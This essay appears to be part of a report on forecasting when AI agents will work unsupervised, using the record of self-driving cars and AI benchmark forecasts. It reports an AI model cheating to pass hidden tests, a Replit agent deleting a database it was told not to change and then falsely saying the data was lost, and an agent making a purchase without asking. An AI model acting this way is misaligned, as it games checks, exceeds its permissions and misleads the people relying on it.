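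Agents can also cheat to pass the check. METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. The model submitted code that revealed information about the hidden tests on one task, and extracted source code that detailed the expected answer on another. Metavert reports that the model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR did not consider either figure robust. A check that an agent can pass by cheating does not improve reliability, and may hide failures from the people relying on it.

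For some work, nobody has a good automatic check. Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Training by trial and error has produced large gains in programming and mathematics partly because a computer can score the attempts. It is harder to use for tasks such as choosing a research direction, where a choice may take years to prove right or wrong.

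### How far software escapes the limits on machines

Software costs almost nothing to distribute. Waymo needs cars, depots and staff in every new city, whereas a company that improves an agent can give the new version to all its customers the same day. But flaws spread just as quickly. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. A million agents running on one model could fail together, much as Waymo's cars all needed help at once when San Francisco lost power.

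People can undo many software errors, but not a collision. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. It also told him the data could not be restored. Lemkin recovered the data anyway, but only because a copy existed and he noticed the loss.

Backups can't undo an agent's actions in the outside world. In February 2025, the Washington Post's technology columnist, Geoffrey Fowler, asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery, without asking him. An agent with access to a company's accounts could make the same mistake with a much larger sum. Security breaches are even harder to reverse, because nobody can make stolen data secret again. METR has investigated how agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging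 Face, a site that hosts AI models.

An agent's owner has to pay for computing but doesn't have to build a fleet. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on programming agents. A year at that rate would cost about $8.4 million, far more than most employees cost. Prices for the same performance have tended to fall, and customers can rent computers by the hour, so the cost of computing limits agents less than the need to build a fleet limits taxis. Even so, an agent may be able to do a job without being the cheapest way to do it.

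Law and hardware don't explain the whole delay. Even without those limits, machines needed human help in chess for 17 to 21 years, although AI is advancing much faster now.

### When forecasts of AI were too late

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. The institute's review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, reports the probabilities they had given to four AI results that later happened.

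| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score achieved on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The averages were 24.6% for experts and 9.7% for superforecasters. All four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they should count as one or two misses rather than four, just as the executives' promises about cars should not count as 18.

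Forecasters in the same tournament made the opposite error about physical technology. The experts' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 60 times the actual amount, and the superforecasters' was 32 times. The gap that Kott and Perconti found between physical and information technologies is consistent with this pattern.

Surveys of AI researchers have also moved towards earlier dates. Katja Grace and colleagues asked when there would be an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answer was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. In the surveys of robot makers in 1977 and 1979, by contrast, the dates moved later. The shift among researchers shows that they changed their minds, but it doesn't show that the earlier forecast was wrong, because the dates are still decades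 away. The wording of the question changed the answer even more than the year of the survey did. When the 2023 survey asked about automating every occupation, the answer was 2116.

Forecasts since then have missed in both directions. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who now works at METR, forecast a median of 24 hours for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, expected more than 100 hours by December if anyone could measure it. She also argued that long projects may not need equally long horizons, because teams of agents could split them into parts. A month's work can often be divided into shorter tasks, although some tasks, such as fixing a single bug, are hard to split.

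People who expected a sudden acceleration have been too early. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach a 50% horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours 17 minutes. A commenter on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) noted that a curve in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid progress, showed an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5.2 reached 66 minutes that December, and Mythos Preview was still below four hours the following April.

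At least one company met its target for agents on time. In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and that month it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had succeeded. OpenAI judged its own success and defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is supervised autonomy, so the success resembles Musk's two correct forecasts of driver assistance more than a forecast of driverless taxis. The target also included no minimum success rate, so OpenAI could meet it with agents that completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

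The records of machines and AI models conflict less than they seem to. A test score is most like a demonstration, because it shows that a model has done a task in a trial. Forecasts of demonstrations did fairly well for machines too. Three of four came true on time, compared with none of the 15 forecasts of restricted service. When AI beats expectations on tests, there is therefore reason to expect the next test result sooner, but much less reason to expect that companies will let agents do whole jobs alone sooner.

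### Which agent tasks resemble driving

The table compares agent tasks on the features that slowed the machines.

| Feature | Machine record is a good guide | Machine record is a poor guide |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Sending payments, or deleting records that have no backup | Editing code when earlier versions are saved |
| Cost of an error | Changing a patient's medication | Drafting a memo that a colleague will read |
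| Ease of checking | Choosing a research direction | Writing a proof that a computer can verify |
| Law | Work that requires a licence or a named responsible person | A company's internal tools |
| Hardware | Running a laboratory or a warehouse | Work done entirely on rented computers |

Ease of checking probably matters most, because a good check before the agent acts can make the other features less important. If software can confirm that a payment matches an approved invoice before it is sent, it matters less that the payment is hard to reverse. A later check still helps with code, which can be corrected, but it comes too late for medication a patient has already taken.

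Many jobs combine work that can be tested safely with work in which a mistake can do serious harm. An agent that moves a bank's records to a new system can write the program and test it on copies as often as necessary, and the record of machines is little help in predicting how soon it will do that well. Running the program on the live accounts is much more like driving, since a mistake could affect every customer at once. A forecast of when agents will do the whole job alone should be based on whichever part will take longer to automate.

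## How to make a forecast about AI agents from the record

A promise that AI agents will soon work without supervision has little chance of coming true on time if judged by the record of machines, and a better chance if judged by the record of digital technologies. Combining the two records gives a promise of such work within two years about a one-in-three chance of coming true on time, with a range of roughly 19% to 46%. The question in the worked example is whether, by the end of 2028, models at a leading AI developer will lead most of its research without a person approving individual tasks.

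### Step 1: define the event

The four tests for machines need only small changes to suit agents.

| Test | An AI agent passes if | Example in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | it has finished a whole task in a trial with nobody stepping in | It improves a training method once, from idea to result |
| Restricted service | it does the work routinely within set limits, with nobody approving single tasks but people on call | It runs experiments every day and alerts a researcher when one goes wrong |
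| Unassisted service | it does the same with no people on call | It also sorts out every failed experiment |
| Unrestricted autonomy | it takes on any task that a skilled employee in the job would | It also chooses what to study and when to give up |

The worked question is about restricted service, in which people may still set the goals and the budget and check a sample of the results afterwards. If a researcher has to approve each experiment before it starts, it is supervised autonomy.

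A forecaster can misread the word "lead" here. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks that make up AI research and rates how far models have automated each one, from 0 to 5. In its *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a model that "leads" a task is at level 4. It completes most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. The model works "end to end with little or no human involvement" only at level 5. The worked question is therefore about something close to level 5.

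"Most" is ambiguous too. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. Measured in hours, agents already do about three quarters of the work:

3.1 ÷ (3.1 + 1) ≈ 76%

eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI hasn't shown that 3.1 times the running time yields 3.1 times the scientific output. A count of tasks on a fixed list is harder to inflate, but it gives watching a training run the same weight as choosing a research direction. The forecaster should keep to the list as it stood in June 2026, since Epoch AI expects to revise it. Some tasks may also disappear. For example, models that pass results directly to other models may not need to write summary memos.

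A checkable version of the question is whether, by 31 December 2028, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI will have gone three months with models doing more than half the tasks on that list and nobody approving individual tasks.

The forecast also needs an outside judge, because a developer could reach the milestone in 2028 without outsiders being able to confirm it. METR spent 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to host evaluators from several organisations, who would check figures of this kind. One workable rule is to score the forecast as "no" unless an outside evaluator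 has confirmed the event by the middle of 2029. The forecaster should then lower the probability a little to account for this rule.

### Step 2: describe the present

Anthropic's figures for August and September 2026 range from over 90% to zero, depending on what they count.

| Work at Anthropic | Share | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Code contributions that its model Claude writes, September | Over 90% | Direct and review the work |
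| Research in which AI collaborates with people, August | Over 90% | Vary from close direction to approval |
| Research that Claude leads, August | 26% | Supervise, correct and approve |
| Research that Claude does fully autonomously, August | None | Not applicable |

The first figure comes from Anthropic's October securities filing, and the others appear in KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. The 26% figure for August is an estimate based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The share was under 1% in February and 1% in March. A straight line through the March and August figures would pass 50% early in 2027, but that would be a forecast of supervised work, and the starting point for the worked question is zero.

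Over six months, OpenAI's researchers had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to eWeek. Fortune (2026) reports that people at the company still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

Many programmers now let their agents act without approving each step. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to an Anthropic study summarised in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while users with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experience probably made users more trusting, but warier users may also have quit before reaching 750 sessions.

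Users approved 97% of Claude Code's requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. In August 2026 the company began switching subscribers to a mode in which software checks each action instead. In its tests, people caught a disguised dangerous command 13.6% of the time, and the software did so 89% of the time. Sessions with manual approval also led to serious unintended harm more often, in 6.3% of cases against 2.4% with the software checks. Users may have kept manual approval for riskier work, which would explain some of that gap. Still, a person who approves 97% of requests is barely supervising, like the commuters who stopped watching the road in Google's cars.

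Letting an agent run commands without approval is a much smaller step than letting it carry out whole projects. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The outcome in the worked question would require people to hand over some decisions about what to do as well.

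### Step 3: score the agent forecasts that are due

Few forecasts about agents are old enough to score. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in his essay *Reflections* that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. He gave no probability and no test. Companies did begin using programming agents regularly in 2025, so the first half came true on time. The second half is harder to judge. Pogorelec reports that agents at OpenAI were still working fewer hours than people in June 2026, though hours measure effort rather than output. If we date the change to that summer, when agents overtook people in hours, the forecast took about 19 months to come true instead of 12, a delay ratio of 1.6.

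In March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more specific forecast that AI would be writing 90% of all code in three to six months. The Information mentioned the forecast after that period ended. His delay ratio depends on whose code we count and which end of his range we use.

| Code that has to reach 90% | Reached | Months taken | Ratio, if six months allowed | Ratio, if three months allowed |
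|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some teams at Anthropic | October 2025 | 7 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| All contributions at Anthropic | September 2026 | 18 | 3 | 6 |
| All code everywhere | Not shown by December 2026 | At least 21 | At least 3.5 | At least 7 |

The range of 1.2 to 6 is too wide to support a precise conclusion about delays. Only the last row matches what Amodei predicted, and on that reading his forecast is still open. But progress at his company was very fast. Claude's share of the code merged into Anthropic's production software rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026, according to the website The State of AI.

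A company where models write 90% of the code and people read all of it would satisfy Amodei's forecast, but it would not pass the test of restricted service, because the models would still be supervised. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

| Forecaster | Made | Due | Event | Outcome | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | January 2025 | End of 2025 | Agents join the workforce and change companies' output | First half on time; second half disputable | 1 to about 1.6 |
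| Amodei | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | AI writes 90% of all code | Reached at Anthropic; open elsewhere | 1.2 to 6, or open |
| OpenAI | Autumn 2025 | September 2026 | "Automated research intern" | Met, by its own account | 1 |
| OpenAI | Autumn 2025 | March 2028 | Automated AI researcher | Not yet due | None yet |

Both of OpenAI's goals are for supervised work. The company wants its automated researcher to operate "under human supervision". None of the four forecasts was for restricted service, so the hit rate for the worked question has to come from other technologies.

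### Step 4: combine the reference classes

Suppose that forecasts like this one come true on time 10% of the time for machines and 55% of the time for digital capabilities. The first figure is at the upper end of the estimate for restricted service. The second is illustrative, and lower than the success rates that lenient studies found for computing. If *w* is the weight on machines, then:

chance = *w* × 10% + (1 − *w*) × 55%

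| Weight on machines | Chance of coming true on time |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 19% |

The weight on machines should depend on how closely the work resembles driving. A low weight makes sense because much of AI research consists of writing and running code, which software can test. The question also requires only a little over half the tasks, so a developer could leave the choice of research directions to people and still pass. But studies mostly scored digital forecasts on whether a technology existed, while this question depends on whether a company will let it work alone, which supports a higher weight. Equal weights seem a fair compromise and give 33%. The hit rate for machines is uncertain, however, and if it were 30%, the forecast would be about 43%.

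These hit rates come from dates that someone believed in enough to announce, so they would be too high for a date that nobody in the field expects. OpenAI's goal for March 2028 comes closest to the worked question, and even if the company meets it, only nine months would remain to stop approving tasks. By comparison, Rio Tinto's ore trains, on private track with no passengers, ran under supervision for more than a year before the drivers left.

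The delay ratios give a second estimate. Suppose a chief executive promised in December 2026 that the event would happen within two years. The table multiplies those two years by the smallest, median and largest delay ratios from recent road-vehicle forecasts that came true.

| Delay ratio | Time taken | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.8 years | Autumn 2029 |
| 2.0 | 4 years | December 2030 |
| 3.4 | 6.8 years | Autumn 2033 |

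Because the ratios come only from vehicles, they represent the machine side of the calculation. We can mix them with the digital side as before. About 53% of the road forecasts had come true by a ratio of 2, which here means the end of 2030. If 75% of digital forecasts would have come true by then (another illustrative figure), equal weights give:

0.5 × 53% + 0.5 × 75% = 64%

The chance rises from 33% at the end of 2028 to 64% at the end of 2030, passing 50% around the beginning of 2030. Publishing both the 2028 and 2030 probabilities gives readers more information than publishing a single year.

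### Step 5: watch for signs that should move the forecast

New evidence should change the forecast according to how much more likely that evidence is if the event is coming than if it isn't. This is easiest to calculate with odds. A 33% chance is odds of about 1 to 2. Evidence that is twice as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't raises the odds to 1 to 1, or 50%. Evidence that is half as likely lowers them to 1 to 4, or 20%.

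| Sign | Raises the chance | Lowers the chance |
|---|---|---|
| Agents per supervisor | The number rises and people step in less often | The number stalls |
| Unrequested actions | They become rarer as agents get more freedom | An incident makes companies restrict agents |
| Insurance and liability | Insurers cover work that nobody approved | Policies exclude it or require a person's signature |
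| Rules on approval | Rules accept automatic checks and later audits | Rules require a person to approve each task |

OpenAI's agents work 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, or about three agents for each person, while Waymo has roughly 43 cars for each remote assistant. The comparison is crude because researchers do more than supervise. If OpenAI's figure reached 30 while interventions fell, that would be strong evidence that people had stopped checking individual tasks. If interventions didn't fall, the rise might only mean that agents were waiting longer for attention.

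Rates of unrequested action are harder to interpret. Anthropic screens every action that agents take on its main internal platform, where about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August. KSL reports that the screening blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. Some of those blocks may have been false alarms, and the screening may have missed other actions that it should have stopped. A falling rate could mean better-behaved agents or less sensitive screening, so a forecaster should also look for incidents that people discovered later. OpenAI has promised to publish reports of unexpected behaviour regularly, and began with six.

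Insurance terms are useful evidence because insurers lose money if they misjudge the risk. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard clauses excluding claims arising from generative AI to general liability policies. Dropping those clauses for companies whose agents act without human approval would be better evidence of autonomy than a developer's announcement. It would be more informative about agents that handle customers' money than about agents that do research inside a laboratory, where the developer bears most of the loss.

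The strongest recent reason to expect an earlier date is METR's finding about Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises it: the company is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two:

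1. Better models come from more computing power and from better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must be improving two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Better methods in turn need both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the work has to speed up by the square of that figure, which is four to nine times.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the necessary speed-up today may be about ten times.

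Anthropic's staff informally estimate their speed-up at about 12 times. Cotra thinks that if this speed-up keeps compounding, the dates could be much earlier than most outside researchers have projected. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts progress several months ahead of the scenario *AI 2027*.

The first number in Cotra's chain is uncertain, and squaring it magnifies the uncertainty. Lorica notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. The acceleration comes mainly from AI helping researchers. According to Globaia, METR found that AI working with full autonomy can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life".

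Nor does faster research mean that a developer will stop approving tasks. It helps to split the forecast in two:

chance of the event = chance that agents could run unsupervised × chance that the developer allows it if they could

With illustrative figures of 66% and 50%, the product is 33%. METR's finding might raise the first figure to 80%, but it also worries the people who decide. If the second figure then fell to 40%, the product would be 32%, almost the same as before.

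OpenAI says it does not know how to achieve fully self-improving AI safely, and Pogorelec reports that the company paused some training after a security incident this year. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers adopt limits based partly on how well a newly trained model predicts text, and cross each limit only when they can monitor their models well enough. Responding for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". He sees drawbacks in measuring text prediction, however, which leaves out the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve problems.

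But developers can oversee agents without approving each task. Anthropic has already replaced human approval of individual commands with an automatic check for many customers, and it could do something similar with research tasks while auditing the results. Human review slows its engineers down, so it has a reason to try. The second figure therefore depends mostly on whether developers and any regulator come to accept automatic monitoring as oversight.

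### Common mistakes

A forecaster can easily count the same delays twice. The 33% hit rate for machines already includes the years that companies spent waiting for regulators, insurers and nervous managers. Halving that rate because "they might not be allowed to" counts those delays again, as does doubling the time allowed because promises usually slip. Splitting the question into "could" and "is allowed to" is another way to reach the same estimate, so the result should not be multiplied by the base rate.

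People also tend to change a prediction's test partway through. After his deadline had passed, Amodei said that models were writing 90% of the code at Anthropic, then immediately limited the claim to some teams. The State of AI describes a claim that was broadened instead, from Claude writing 80% of Anthropic's code to 80% of its engineers having moved to agents. For the worked question, the most likely mistake is to accept the share of research that models "lead" as the test, because that share could pass 50% in 2027 while a person still approves every result.

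A forecast that misses its date may still come true later. More than half of the forecasts of restricted service for machines came true after their dates. In September 2025, a reader could correctly mark Amodei's forecast as missed, but anyone who also concluded that models would not write most of the code even at Anthropic was wrong within eight months.
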